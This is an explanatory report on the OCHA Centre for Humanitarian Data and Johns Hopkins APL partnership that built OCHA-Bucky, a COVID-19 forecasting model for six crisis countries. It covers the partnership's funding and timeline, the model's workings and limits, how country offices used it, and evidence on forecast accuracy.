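# The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: their forecasting partnership

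## Who took part, who paid, and how long did it last?

In March 2020 the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a unit of the United Nations, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory began to build a COVID-19 forecasting model for countries in humanitarian crisis. The model, OCHA-Bucky, projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths two or four weeks ahead for Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. The partners made its code public in October 2020. A $500,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, covered part of the cost. The latest evidence of joint work dates from 2021.

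### The two organisations

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates the international response to emergencies. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data began work in The Hague in 2017 to increase the use and impact of data in aid work. The Centre manages the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), an open platform on which organisations share data sets about crises, such as population counts, administrative boundaries and food prices. HDX grew from about 800 data sets at its launch in 2014 to more than 18,200 at the start of 2021, according to the Centre's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2021* (2021). More than 1.3 million people used it in 2020, about twice as many as the year before.

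APL is a research centre of Johns Hopkins University that works mainly for the US Department of Defense and other US government agencies. It had more than 20 years' experience designing electronic disease surveillance systems. *APL COVID-19 Response Activities*, an overview of the lab's pandemic work, describes projects with American military, federal, state and local partners and does not mention OCHA. APL also had its own COVID-19 model, JHUAPL-Bucky, which forecast the epidemic in US counties and contributed to the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

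### Why the Centre wanted forecasts

Humanitarian agencies have mostly sent aid after a disaster. Anticipatory action means releasing aid before a predicted shock, which requires a forecast, money arranged in advance and an agreed plan for using it. Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA in 2019, wanted the organisation to work this way, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data (2019) quoted his appeal "to get ahead, to be more anticipatory" in the factsheet for its new forecasting programme.

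Visiting fellows at the Centre had already piloted models for Somalia and South Sudan in 2018 and 2019, and in April 2019 more than a dozen partner organisations had attended a workshop on the state of the field. That autumn the Centre added a core workstream on predictive analytics, which uses current and past data to estimate what is likely to happen. A new team lead had just arrived from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre. In its launch post, the Centre said it would develop models and support those of its partners, arrange expert review of models, and train and connect the people who use them. It also admitted that its staff lacked expertise in fields like climate science and food insecurity and that it would have to find this elsewhere.

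Its examples did not include epidemiology. The workstream was about six months old when the pandemic began, and OCHA was preparing anticipatory action mainly for floods in Bangladesh and drought in Chad, Ethiopia, Malawi and Somalia. The only disease it was preparing for was cholera, in sub-Saharan Africa.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data was also short of data. When it announced the Rockefeller grant, it wrote that it had struggled to find subnational figures for conditions such as tuberculosis and HIV. It had no data on people's movements, so it used road density as a stand-in. It also couldn't simply use a model from a richer country. Esteban Sacco, deputy head of OCHA's office in South Sudan, said in the Rockefeller Foundation's *On the Frontline in Fragile Countries* that models for Europe, the United States or China relied on variables such as age and medical conditions, but his office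 wanted other information about how people lived. One example was the young women in South Sudan who are chronically malnourished and spend hours a day cooking over indoor fires.

The Centre had a data platform, a network of country offices and a small forecasting team, but apparently no epidemic model and nobody whose main job was building one. The last two points are inferences. In its accounts of the project, the Centre praised APL as a strong technical partner but didn't explain why it chose APL over, say, a university epidemiology department.

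### Who did what

The Rockefeller Foundation wrote in July 2020 that "OCHA is collecting the data and APL is creating the models." Collecting the data was slow because only two of the six countries published local case counts in machine-readable form. For the other four, the HDX team copied the numbers each week from health ministries' PDF reports.

The Centre's analysts contributed to both the model and its inputs, and OCHA kept a separate code repository for preparing each country's settings. The analysts also wrote the regular reports for the country offices, whose staff and local partners helped fit the model to conditions in each country. APL supplied the parent model and most of the modellers, and HDX lists APL as the contributor of the published forecast files.

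Jason Lee, a biostatistician with a background in public health, led the partnership for APL. Jessica Dymond, a senior research scientist who works on synthetic biology and biosecurity, was another lead, and Sheri Lewis, a specialist in disease surveillance in poorer countries, managed the programme area. The Centre for Humanitarian Data credited eleven people at APL, including Lee and Dymond, in the methodology paper for OCHA-Bucky. The first person listed is Matthew Kinsey, whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub hosts the parent model.

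At the Centre, Sarah Telford was the head and Leonardo Milano led the predictive analytics team. Manu Singh worked on the project as a consultant in mid-2020. The methodology paper credits Milano, Josée Poirier, Tinka Valentijn and Monica Turner from the Centre. Turner, who had trained as an astrophysicist, was on secondment from MapAction, a charity that makes maps for emergency responders. In an August 2020 Geospatial World article, *Cracking the data before the crisis*, Turner counted MapAction and the OCHA country offices as partners in the project alongside APL. The paper credits eleven people from APL, which is consistent with APL being the main builder, though the credits don't show how many hours anyone worked.

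### Who paid

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $500,000 for one year from 1 May 2020. The grant went to OCHA, and the Rockefeller Foundation set out three purposes for it:

- **Models.** The Centre would pair data scientists with OCHA country offices that could not build predictive models themselves, and would support modelling of COVID-19's effect on humanitarian operations in Afghanistan, the DRC, Sudan, South Sudan and elsewhere.
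- **Peer review.** The Centre would run a rapid procedure for having outside experts assess predictive models.
- **Data gaps.** The Centre would use HDX to find out which data were missing, approach organisations that might supply them, and publish a yearly report on progress.

No public source supports $500,000 as the cost of OCHA-Bucky. The grant of that amount also paid for other work, and it began in May, after the partnership had started in March, so it did not cover the model's first weeks. The Centre thanked the foundation for an "early investment" that had let it speed up at a critical time, which suggests that the work was already under way with other funds.

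Those funds probably came from the Centre's regular donors. In its release announcement, the Centre thanked the governments of the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom, and the municipality of The Hague, for supporting the predictive analytics workstream and the Centre as a whole. The methodology paper lists the same four governments as funders of the work on the model, but not The Hague. Neither document gives amounts.

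The Rockefeller Foundation and the Centre both described APL as a partner under the grant, but neither announced how much of the money APL received, if any. No contract between OCHA and APL, or separate grant to APL for this project, has come to light. APL may have worked as a paid subcontractor, used its own research budget, or combined the two. It is also unclear who paid for JHUAPL-Bucky, the earlier work on which the joint project was built. Any estimate of the full cost would have to include that work and Turner's secondment.

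### From March to October 2020

The team built its first model for Afghanistan, where the virus had spread from the rural west as people crossed the border from Iran. Elsewhere, it typically spread outwards from a big city. By 24 June, when the European Journalism Centre (2020) published an interview with Milano in *The power of predictive analytics*, the team had extended the model to the DRC, South Sudan and Sudan. Milano promised a report within weeks, before the epidemic's expected peak in those countries.

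In July the Centre began working with OCHA's country offices and their partners to adjust the model to local data. Forecast files for Afghanistan appeared on HDX on 4 August, and those for South Sudan followed a day later. Iraq and Somalia joined the first four countries before the autumn release.

The Centre announced OCHA-Bucky and published its code on 28 October 2020. The methodology paper, *OCHA-Bucky* (2020), followed on 30 October. The partners also presented the model at an online event, which the UN Innovation Network advertised in *Modeling COVID-19 to inform Humanitarian Operations* as the launch of a "digital public good" that others could review, adapt or extend. The Centre set no closing date and wrote that it would keep running the model every two weeks "for as long as it's useful".

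### When did it end?

Only the grant has a firm end date. It was for one year from 1 May 2020, so it was due to end in late April 2021, and neither the foundation nor the Centre appears to have announced an extension.

The forecasts are harder to date because their stated coverage on HDX ends months before the dates on their files. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab's *Afghanistan* (2020), the forecast series for that country, has a stated coverage of 29 July to 30 November 2020, but its files have a modification date of 4 July 2021. The lab's *South Sudan* (2020) has a stated coverage ending on 27 September 2020, and its files date from 1 January 2021. Every later entry in the visible activity logs comes from an HDX program that automatically refreshes a data set's status, so those entries are not evidence that anyone was still forecasting.

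The forecast files were modified after the period they are listed as covering. The team may have kept uploading new forecasts without updating the coverage dates, which happens often enough on data platforms, or somebody may have replaced or reformatted old files months after the last forecast. Both modification dates are public holidays in the United States, which makes a scheduled or bulk change a little more plausible. The last sign of activity on the forecast files is from 4 July 2021, but the last actual forecast may be older.

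The forecasts continued into the new year. In January 2021, the Centre wrote in *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2021* that OCHA field offices in all six countries were using the model and that work on adding vaccination was in progress. The same report contains a likely reason for the project's decline. Some of the local data the model needed were no longer being maintained, including the health ministries' case and death counts and a data set on government restrictions, and several countries had begun to report only intermittently. A model that estimates the spread of a disease from recent case counts cannot do much without them. Still, the Centre never gave this as a reason for stopping, and no notice that the forecasts had stopped has come to light.

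*OCHA-Bucky Model*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's description of its code repository, dates the collaboration from March 2020 but gives no end date, and a description cannot show when anyone last worked on the program. APL seems to have kept its own model going for longer. The instructions for JHUAPL-Bucky on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, include an example run from 4 June 2022, but this is evidence only about APL's model, not about any work with OCHA.

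The January 2021 report is the last dated document found in which the Centre mentions APL. After the OCHA-Bucky announcement, the Centre's list of the forecasting team's posts moves to other subjects, with a call for peer reviewers and a piece on drought in Ethiopia in May 2021, then data for anticipatory action and a typhoon model in 2022. None of the titles names APL. MapAction's secondee had also moved on to other problems. In Geoawesome's *The growing importance of data science and anticipatory action in humanitarianism*, written after the Central American hurricanes of November 2020, MapAction described the COVID-19 model as still in use but listed its continuing work with the Centre under flood forecasting.

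The joint work lasted at least ten months, from March 2020 to January 2021, and at most about sixteen if the July 2021 files were real forecasts. It most likely lapsed during the first half of 2021, around the time the grant ran out. Neither partner has said whether the main reason was money, the failing data or falling demand from country offices.

### The Centre's forecasting since then

The Centre turned its attention back to the work it had planned before the pandemic, which had continued throughout. In July 2020, while the COVID-19 team was preparing its first public forecasts, a flood forecast for Bangladesh set off a payment from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund before the water peaked. The Centre's main job in such schemes is to design the trigger, the forecast value at which the fund pays out. By 2022 it had supported anticipatory action plans in more than a dozen countries.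 According to the overview on its website in June 2026, the fund had paid out more than $100 million since 2020 under triggers that the Centre developed with OCHA offices. The Centre's business plan for 2023 to 2027 keeps data science and anticipatory work among its priorities, and the Centre still invites outside experts to review models. APL appears on neither page and has no visible part in the Centre's forecasting today.

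## How did the OCHA-Bucky model work?

OCHA-Bucky was an SEIR model, a type that epidemiologists use to simulate diseases that pass from person to person. An SEIR model divides a population into four groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, exposed people have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people can no longer catch it. If S, E, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, the simplest version has four equations:

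- **dS/dt = −βSI.** Susceptible people catch the disease faster when more people are infectious. The number β combines how often people meet with how easily the virus passes between them.
- **dE/dt = βSI − σE.** Newly infected people join the exposed group and stay there for an average of 1/σ days.
- **dI/dt = σE − γI.** They then become infectious, for an average of 1/γ days.
- **dR/dt = γI.** After that they count as recovered.

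The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The effective reproduction number is the same average under current conditions. An epidemic grows when the effective number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

In its methodology paper, the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data listed what models of this type leave out, including births, vaccination, reinfection and migration into or out of the area. Most of these omissions matter little over two or four weeks, but leaving out migration was a bigger problem for Afghanistan, where people crossing from Iran had brought in the virus.

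### Age groups, districts and random runs

One set of four groups for a whole country would hide too much, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people and reached different places at different times. APL's US model therefore has a separate SEIR model for each age group in each county, as the laboratory explains in its *Model Description*. OCHA-Bucky kept this structure, with districts in place of counties. The standard input has 16 age groups, so a country with 100 districts would need 1,600 sub-models.

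Two tables link the sub-models. A contact matrix holds estimates of how often people of each age meet people of every other age, and a mobility matrix holds the strength of the connection between each pair of districts. The rate at which people in each age group and district catch the virus depends on both matrices and on how infectious the virus is.

The model also splits the infectious group into three. After the exposed stage, a person has an asymptomatic, mild or severe infection. The Centre assumed that 40% of infections never cause symptoms and that people with these infections are three quarters as infectious as others. People with asymptomatic or mild infections recover. Those with severe infections either recover after a longer illness or die, and the odds depend on age:

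| Age | Severe share of symptomatic cases (η) | Case fatality ratio (φ) | Average days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.7% | 0.05% | 4.9 |
| 50–64 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 7.6 |
| 65+ | 7.4% | 1.3% | 8.1 |

Out of 1,000 infected people aged 65 or over, about 400 would have no symptoms, 556 would have a mild illness and 44 a severe one, and 8 would die. Out of 1,000 infected people under 50, about 10 would fall severely ill and probably none would die.

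These ratios describe Americans and come from planning scenarios that the CDC published for modellers. The fatality ratios match those that CBS News reported from the first set of scenarios, which the CDC based on data collected before 29 April 2020. The hospitalisation ratios match those in a June summary, Resolve to Save Lives' *COVID 19 Science Metrics* (2020). At that point the CDC put the asymptomatic share at 35%, not 40%, so by October the modellers had updated some of their inputs but not the severity ratios.

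The Centre changed the meaning of "hospitalisation". In the United States the ratio refers to people admitted to hospital. Where care is scarce, the Centre used it for people with severe symptoms, whether or not they reached a hospital. But it kept the American fatality ratios. The table implies that about 18% of severely ill people over 65 die, a figure that depends on oxygen and intensive care. The true share was probably higher in South Sudan or Somalia. The program could also estimate the number of intensive-care beds and ventilators in use, but the Centre warned that nobody had calibrated or validated those figures for poorer countries.

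A single simulation would give only one number for each day, so APL's program repeats the simulation many times with slightly different inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It draws the changes at random and makes them larger for more uncertain inputs. Each run produces one file, according to JHUAPL's *Model Input and Output*, and the program then combines the files into quantiles. For example, if 90% of the runs put a district below 500 cases on a given day, the 0.9 quantile is 500. JHUAPL's *Bucky Model*, the code page for a 2022 version of the US program, lists a default of 100 runs, each forecasting 30 days ahead.

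The resulting range reflects uncertainty in the inputs that the program varies, but not errors that all the runs share, such as a health ministry's count that misses half the deaths.

### What changed from the US model

The US model estimated movement between counties from mobile phone data. For the six countries, the partners instead used road maps from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a volunteer mapping organisation. For each road linking two districts, they multiplied the typical speed by the number of lanes, then added up the results. A two-lane road at 80 km/h and a single-lane road at 30 km/h would give a score of 190. They multiplied this score by the share of people who owned motor vehicles and divided it by the distance between the centres of the two districts.

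The score is a sensible guess at where people could travel, but it doesn't measure their actual movements. It stays the same when fighting or a flood closes a road, and it gives little weight to journeys on foot, which matter in countries with many displaced people.

The contact matrices were also partly guesswork. They came from Prem, Cook and Jit (2017), who had projected contact rates for 152 countries from surveys and population data. Afghanistan was not among them, so the modellers used Pakistan's rates, according to *Graph Information*, JHUAPL's guide to the input data. To estimate each district's age structure, the Centre combined boundaries from HDX with WorldPop's gridded population estimates and scaled the totals to match UN figures.

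The biggest addition was vulnerability. The Centre wanted the model to reflect risks that are common in humanitarian crises, and it chose food insecurity and smoke from indoor cooking. For each district it estimated ν, the fraction of people at higher risk, and it assumed that these people were 1.5 times as likely as others of their age to fall severely ill. The severe share for an age group then becomes:

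η(ν) = (1 − ν)η + Vνη

Here η is the ordinary severe share from the table and V is the relative risk, 1.5. For people aged 65 or over in a district where 40% of the population is vulnerable:

η(0.4) = (0.6 × 0.074) + (1.5 × 0.4 × 0.074) = 0.0444 + 0.0444 = 0.0888

Severe cases rise from 74 to about 89 per 1,000 people with symptoms, an increase of 20%. Deaths also rise by 20%, because the model calculates them as a share of severe cases. Even if everyone in a district were vulnerable, the adjustment would raise severe cases by only 50%.

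The Centre calculated a separate share of people at risk for each factor. For food insecurity, it counted people living in areas at phase 3 ("crisis") or worse on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the standard five-phase scale of hunger. For cooking smoke, it took the World Health Organization's urban and rural figures for the use of solid fuels such as wood and charcoal, then weighted them by how urban each district was. If 90% of rural people and 20% of urban people in a country cook with solid fuel, the share in a district that is three quarters rural is (0.75 × 90%) + (0.25 × 20%), or 72.5%.

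The Centre then set ν to the larger of the two shares. Adding them would have double-counted the many people who are both food insecure and exposed to smoke. If 40% of the example district were food insecure, the sum would be 112.5% of the population. But taking the larger share assumes that the two groups overlap as much as possible, so it gives the lowest possible estimate of how many people have at least one risk factor. The smaller share also has no effect. If food insecurity in the example district rose from 40% to 70%, ν would stay at 72.5% and the forecast would not change. A famine might hardly change the forecast in a mostly rural country where nearly everyone cooks over a fire.

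The model gave no extra weight to people with both risks either. It treated the malnourished young women whom Sacco had described in South Sudan the same as well-fed women who also cooked over indoor fires.

The evidence for the size of the effect was thin. For food insecurity, the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data relied on research linking body weight to severe influenza and other respiratory infections, and for smoke it cited a 2010 review. It estimated from the literature that people who cook with solid fuel are 1.8 times as likely to become severely ill, but the model used 1.5 for all vulnerable people. The paper does not explain the difference. Using 1.8 would raise the severe share in the worked example from 0.0888 to 0.0977.

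The Centre also considered diabetes, heart disease and tuberculosis, but left them out because it judged that they were closely correlated with age and sex and would add little. This reasoning is more convincing for diabetes and heart disease than for tuberculosis, which often affects working-age adults. The Centre had also struggled to find local tuberculosis figures, and that alone may have been enough reason to leave the disease out.

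### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Official counts in all six countries missed most infections. To estimate how many, the model compares two case fatality ratios. The expected ratio is the share of symptomatic cases that should end in death, given the ages of the population. The observed ratio is recorded deaths divided by recorded cases, after an allowance of about a week for delays in reporting deaths. If the observed ratio is much higher than expected, the model attributes the gap to missing cases:

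case reporting rate = expected case fatality ratio ÷ observed case fatality ratio

Take an illustrative population in which 90% of people are under 50, 7% are 50 to 64 and 3% are 65 or over. The expected ratio is:

(0.90 × 0.0005) + (0.07 × 0.002) + (0.03 × 0.013) = 0.00098

About one symptomatic case in 1,000 (0.098%) should end in death. If 4% of reported cases died, the reporting rate is 0.00098 ÷ 0.04 = 0.0245, or about 1 in 41 symptomatic cases. If 40% of all infections are asymptomatic, the official count includes about 1 infection in 68.

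The method is useful because it needs only totals that nearly every country publishes. But it also assumes that the death count is complete, which was a risky assumption in Sudan or Afghanistan in 2020. If half of all deaths went unrecorded, the true ratio of deaths to reported cases was 8%, not 4%, the country was reporting only 1 case in 82, and the model would have missed half of the actual cases.

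An expected ratio that is too low causes the opposite error. If poor medical care made COVID-19 twice as deadly as in the United States, the estimate would change from 1 in 41 to about 1 in 20. The published formula for the expected ratio also leaves out vulnerability, even though the model raises its estimate of deaths to account for it elsewhere. Raising the expected ratio by 20% for vulnerability would change the estimate from 1 in 41 to 1 in 34.

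The choice of American figures matters even more. In September 2020, the CDC replaced its estimates with new ones that were much higher for older people. Graham's *A dive into updated CDC guidance on COVID-19 IFRs* listed the new values: 0.003% of infected people under 20 would die, 0.02% of those aged 20 to 49, 0.5% of those aged 50 to 69 and 5.4% of those aged 70 or over. If 55% of the illustrative population is under 20, 35% is 20 to 49, 8.5% is 50 to 69 and 1.5% is older, these values give an expected ratio for symptomatic cases of about 0.0022 and a reporting rate of 1 in 18. The Centre published its methodology seven weeks after the update but used the spring figures. Updating them would have more than halved the estimated number of hidden cases in a population like this one.

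Over a few weeks, an error in the reporting rate should have little effect on the forecast of reported cases, because the model scales reported cases up to estimate the whole epidemic and then scales the results back down. The error does affect the forecast of severe cases. If the model assumed that a country reported 1 case in 41 but the true rate was 1 in 82, the country would need about twice as many hospital beds as the model projected.

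The laboratory kept this method in a later version of the US code. JHUAPL's reference page *bucky.model.estimation* documents a function that estimates the reporting rate from observed and expected fatality.

### Transmission and the effect of restrictions

The model calculated the reproduction number from how quickly cases had been doubling over the seven days before the forecast began, so no one had to enter a transmission rate. The full calculation allows for variation in how long people stay exposed and infectious. A simpler version assumes that each infected person infects others exactly seven days after catching the virus. The reproduction number is then 2^(7/T), where T is the doubling time in days. A doubling time of 7 days gives a reproduction number of 2, and 14 days gives about 1.4.

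Constant under-reporting doesn't distort the estimated growth rate, because a count that always misses 97% of cases still doubles when the epidemic does. Changes in testing do distort it. If a ministry opens a new laboratory and finds twice as many cases in a week, the estimate rises as if the disease were spreading rapidly. Irregular reporting causes similar errors. The model held its parameters constant through each forecast, so a mistaken growth rate affected the full two or four weeks.

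The model could also simulate non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), such as closing schools or wearing masks. The Centre started from a list of government measures kept by ACAPS, a non-profit that analyses humanitarian crises, then added information from people in each country and an estimate of how well the public complied. School closures and the shielding of older people changed the contact matrix. Travel restrictions weakened the links between districts, by 60% on average. All other measures, including masks, hand-washing stations, business closures, partial lockdowns and awareness campaigns, reduced the reproduction number according to how many were in force:

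| Measures in force | Cut in reproduction number | Result if it starts at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 1.2 |
| Two | 60% | 0.8 |
| Three or more | 70% | 0.6 |

If one round of infection takes a week, the number of new infections roughly doubles in four weeks when the second measure is 1.2 and falls by more than half when it is 0.8.

The rule is also very crude, because it counts measures regardless of type. Under it, hand-washing stations and an awareness campaign together cut transmission by 60%, while a partial lockdown alone cuts it by 40%. The same rule appears in JHUAPL's *Non-pharmaceutical Interventions*, part of the US model's documentation, so the partners did not devise it only for countries in crisis. For the effects of NPIs, the Centre cited studies including one of Hong Kong and one of international travel controls. The adjustment for compliance had to account for the many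 people in the six countries who could not afford to stay at home, but the methodology gives no formula for this adjustment.

The model could also count measures twice. A growth rate calculated from last week's cases already reflects the measures in force at the time. If the model then cut the reproduction number again for the same measures, its forecasts would be too low. The methodology does not explain how the partners avoided this. The rule is safest for comparing scenarios, such as adding or lifting a measure, which is how the Centre intended officials to use the model.

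### How local were the local forecasts?

The Centre for Humanitarian Data presented local detail as one of the model's main strengths. In its announcement of 28 October 2020, it said that early projections from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave only national totals, while OCHA-Bucky used recent figures to work out its main parameters "at the subnational level".

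The methodology, published two days later, contradicts much of this in its footnotes. There the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data explained that it calculated the observed case fatality ratio from the World Health Organization's national figures and applied it to every district. It also estimated transmission nationally. Most likely, the announcement described what the program could do, since the US version makes both estimates locally, while the footnotes described how the team ran it for the six countries.

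The team had a good reason to use national figures, which are steadier than district ones. If a district reports three cases one week and six the next, the doubling may be due to chance or a late report. But national totals can hide a local outbreak. Suppose weekly cases fall from 900 to 450 in the capital and rise from 100 to 200 in a distant province. The national total falls from 1,000 to 650, so the model would start from a shrinking epidemic in both places, even though cases in the province had just doubled.

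The estimated reporting rate varied between districts only because their age structures differed. If 5% of a district's people are 65 or over and 9% are 50 to 64, the expected fatality ratio is 0.00126. With the same national observed ratio of 4%, the model would estimate that this district reports 1 case in 32, compared with 1 in 41 in the younger district. The calculation uses no information about local testing, so a remote district that young adults had left for the city could appear to report a larger share of its cases than the city did.

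The district case counts were also often estimates. Most counts were available only by province, so the Centre divided them among districts by population. If a province had 300 cases and two districts, with 200,000 and 100,000 people, the model would start with 200 cases in the first and 100 in the second, even if all 300 patients lived in the same town.

The model still included some real local variation. Provinces started with different numbers of cases, based on actual reports. Districts had their own age structures, shares of vulnerable people and road links, and the model could apply restrictions in one area but not another. Some local evidence therefore supported a forecast that one province would have far more cases than another. Where case data were available only by province, forecast differences between neighbouring districts came from demography, cooking fuel, hunger, roads and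 restrictions, not from evidence that the virus was spreading faster in one of them.

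## How were the forecasts used, and how good were they?

In mid-2020 Esteban Sacco, the deputy head of OCHA's office in South Sudan, spent four hours on a call with partner organisations, trying to agree where to spend $5 million on fighting COVID-19. They chose four urban areas. The Rockefeller Foundation described their judgement of where the risk was highest as "educated guesswork", and Sacco compared it to giving a patient a generic antibiotic for a particular disease. He said more local data would help them decide where to open treatment centres, hand out protective equipment and concentrate on prevention.

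The call came before the first public forecast for South Sudan, so it is evidence that the office needed a model, but not that it used one. It also suggests that predicting where the outbreak would be worst mattered more than predicting the exact number of severe cases. Sacco thought there were "maybe 100 hospital beds" in the country, so forecasts of 300 and 600 severe cases would both have meant far too few beds. But a forecast that put the worst outbreak in the wrong place could have misdirected the $5 million.

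### What the country offices received

By October 2020 the Centre was sending each of the six offices regular reports with projections for the next two or four weeks. According to the Centre, the reports contained national and subnational figures, key messages and notes on the limitations of the data. The team also assigned each region a risk level based on its projected incidence, following guidance from two Harvard centres, one for global health and one for ethics, and their partners. For example, it used model runs from 27 October to map the risk expected across Iraq for 10 November and to project Afghanistan's cases and deaths up to 24 November.

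A risk level is easier to act on than a table of quantiles, but it depends on which cases the team counted. The model estimated both the cases a country would report and a much larger total that included unreported cases. The Centre did not specify in its announcement which estimate determined the risk levels. In a country that reported one case in 41, the choice could change a province from low-risk to high-risk.

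The Centre's accounts also differ on how often the offices received forecasts. The Centre described "weekly projections" in the methodology paper, but it wrote in the announcement that it ran the model every two weeks, and it mentioned "bi-weekly projection reports" in the description of its code. Every two weeks is more likely, because two of the three accounts agree. The reports would show how often they were issued, but they are not among the 112 files in the Centre's public document collection, as listed in AmeriGEOSS's *Repository for PDF files*.

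Some of the output is public on HDX. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab has four files there for Afghanistan: national and provincial projections, each with and without NPIs. It has the same four kinds of file for South Sudan. HDX also has projections for Iraq's governorates and the DRC's provinces.

The Afghan and South Sudanese files give forecasts only at province or state level, although the model simulated every district. This kept the weakest local estimates out of the published data. Sacco's group could not have used the public forecasts to choose between towns, because they covered whole states.

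### Short forecasts and local figures

Early in the pandemic, many modellers tried to project the whole epidemic, including its peak and final size. The Centre chose shorter forecasts, partly because the country offices asked for them and partly because transmission was changing too quickly for longer ones. It gave the example of Somalia, where Imperial College London estimated that the reproduction number fell from about 3 at first to a much lower value by late April 2020.

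A simple calculation shows how much such a change matters. Suppose that 100 people catch the virus in the first week and that each round of infection takes a week. The number of new infections per week would then be:

| Reproduction number | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,100 | 656,100 |
| 1.2 | 207 | 430 |

A projection made in March with the higher number would have been useless by May. Short forecasts limit this kind of error, but a new lockdown or a large gathering in the first week could still spoil a four-week forecast, because the model estimated transmission only once, at the start.

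The team's best example of useful local detail came from Iraq. When the national case count rose sharply, the subnational figures showed that most of the increase came from Baghdad and a few governorates in the northeast. They also showed that the situation in some governorates was still worrying even when daily cases were falling nationally.

Both findings would help anyone dividing up supplies, but it is unclear how much the model contributed to them. HDX already had subnational case counts, and a simple chart of these might have shown the same pattern. The model also used a single national growth rate, so it could not have detected faster spread in one governorate. But it could show where an outbreak was already large and estimate how many people there would fall severely ill.

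The team also learned from its work with the offices that projections had to allow for under-reporting and local risks such as hunger. Officials needed a way to compare restrictions, because governments in the six countries mostly applied them to individual cities or counties. The Centre came to believe that communicating the results was as important as the results themselves.

### Did a forecast change a decision?

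The Centre supplied forecasts to the six offices, and there is some evidence that staff consulted them. The offices asked for shorter projections and helped to fit the model to local conditions. They also set priorities for further work, which led the Centre to consider studying the pandemic's indirect effects on vulnerable people. In January 2021, the Centre still said that its field offices were using the model.

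Other descriptions of its use are vaguer. The UN Innovation Network advertised the launch event as a chance to learn how the model was "being used to inform humanitarian operations", but gave no example. It also wrote that the partners had "piloted" the model, which suggests more tentative use. In Geoawesome, MapAction wrote that the model was supporting short-term operational decisions "in an effort to protect and save more lives". The Centre had used the same phrase in its announcement to describe the model's guiding principle. MapAction seems to have presented the model's purpose as its actual use, so its article is weak evidence that the model was used this way.

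None of these accounts names a decision that a forecast changed. The Iraq examples come closest, but they describe only what the team noticed.

The MapAction article also describes forecasts with a documented effect. Drought indicators for Somalia and Ethiopia triggered an early payment from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, and the Bangladesh flood forecast triggered funding for cash, livestock feed and storage drums. Because the triggers were agreed in advance, the payments show that the forecasts influenced decisions. The Centre described no such trigger for OCHA-Bucky, so its reports might have influenced a decision, such as sending more masks to Baghdad, without anyone recording the connection.

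The forecasts most likely added to what officials already knew and rarely, if ever, changed where money or supplies went. The Centre named no decision that they influenced, though it had good reason to mention a clear success when it was presenting the model to the public and thanking its donors. This omission doesn't prove that the forecasts had no influence.

### Were the forecasts accurate?

Neither the methodology paper nor the announcement compares OCHA-Bucky's projections with what happened later. According to a notice on the European Data Portal, the October 2020 launch event included an evaluation of some initial results, but the notice gives no figures.

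The model's output includes quantiles of reported cases and deaths for each place and date, so an analyst could run a basic test by checking how often the later official count fell between a low quantile and a high one. For example, the count should fall between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles nine times out of ten. The analyst would also need to know when the team made each forecast, since predicting tomorrow's cases is much easier than predicting next month's. The Afghan files have a stated coverage of four months, but each forecast looked at most four weeks ahead, so the files may combine several forecasts, or newer versions may have replaced older ones.

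The parent model, JHUAPL-Bucky, did go through a public test. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States from April 2020 to October 2021. Their main measure was the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges but penalises forecasts when the outcome falls outside them. For a single 95% range, the score is:

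width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Lower scores are better. Suppose one model forecasts 80 to 120 deaths and another forecasts 60 to 140. If 100 people die, each model's score is the width of its range, which is 40 for the first and 80 for the second. If 130 people die, the second model still scores 80, but the first scores 440 because the outcome is 10 deaths above its range and each of those deaths adds a penalty of 40. The full measure is a weighted average of the scores for several ranges and the error of the middle forecast.

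Cramer and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that simply assumed deaths would stay at the previous week's level. They also scored an ensemble, which combined forecasts from all the eligible models:

| Forecast | Relative interval score | Relative average error | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1.05 | 1.06 | 29% | 63% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
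| Ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 53% | 90% |

JHUAPL-Bucky came 22nd out of 28 on the interval score and did slightly worse than the baseline. Its ranges were also much too narrow. About 37% of outcomes fell outside its 95% range, when only 5% should have. For a given state and week, it often ranked in the best or worst quarter of the models, a pattern the researchers traced to overconfidence. Its narrow ranges scored very well when they contained the outcome but were heavily penalized when they missed it.

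OCHA-Bucky may have had the same weakness, because it also repeated a simulation with slightly different inputs. Officials in Kabul or Juba would have been wise to assume its ranges were too narrow.

Forecasting cases proved even harder than forecasting deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat a similar baseline for states and territories. Most teams did worse against the baseline in smaller places. Aid agencies most need a warning when cases are growing, but during the growth phases of three large waves, fewer than half of reported counts fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind.

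### Why the American scores say little about the six countries

OCHA-Bucky handled travel, growth rates and vulnerability differently from the model it was based on. The American scores cover 79 weeks, and OCHA-Bucky was a separate public program for about a year of that time. The scores measure only forecasts of deaths, but the country offices also received projections of cases and severe illness.

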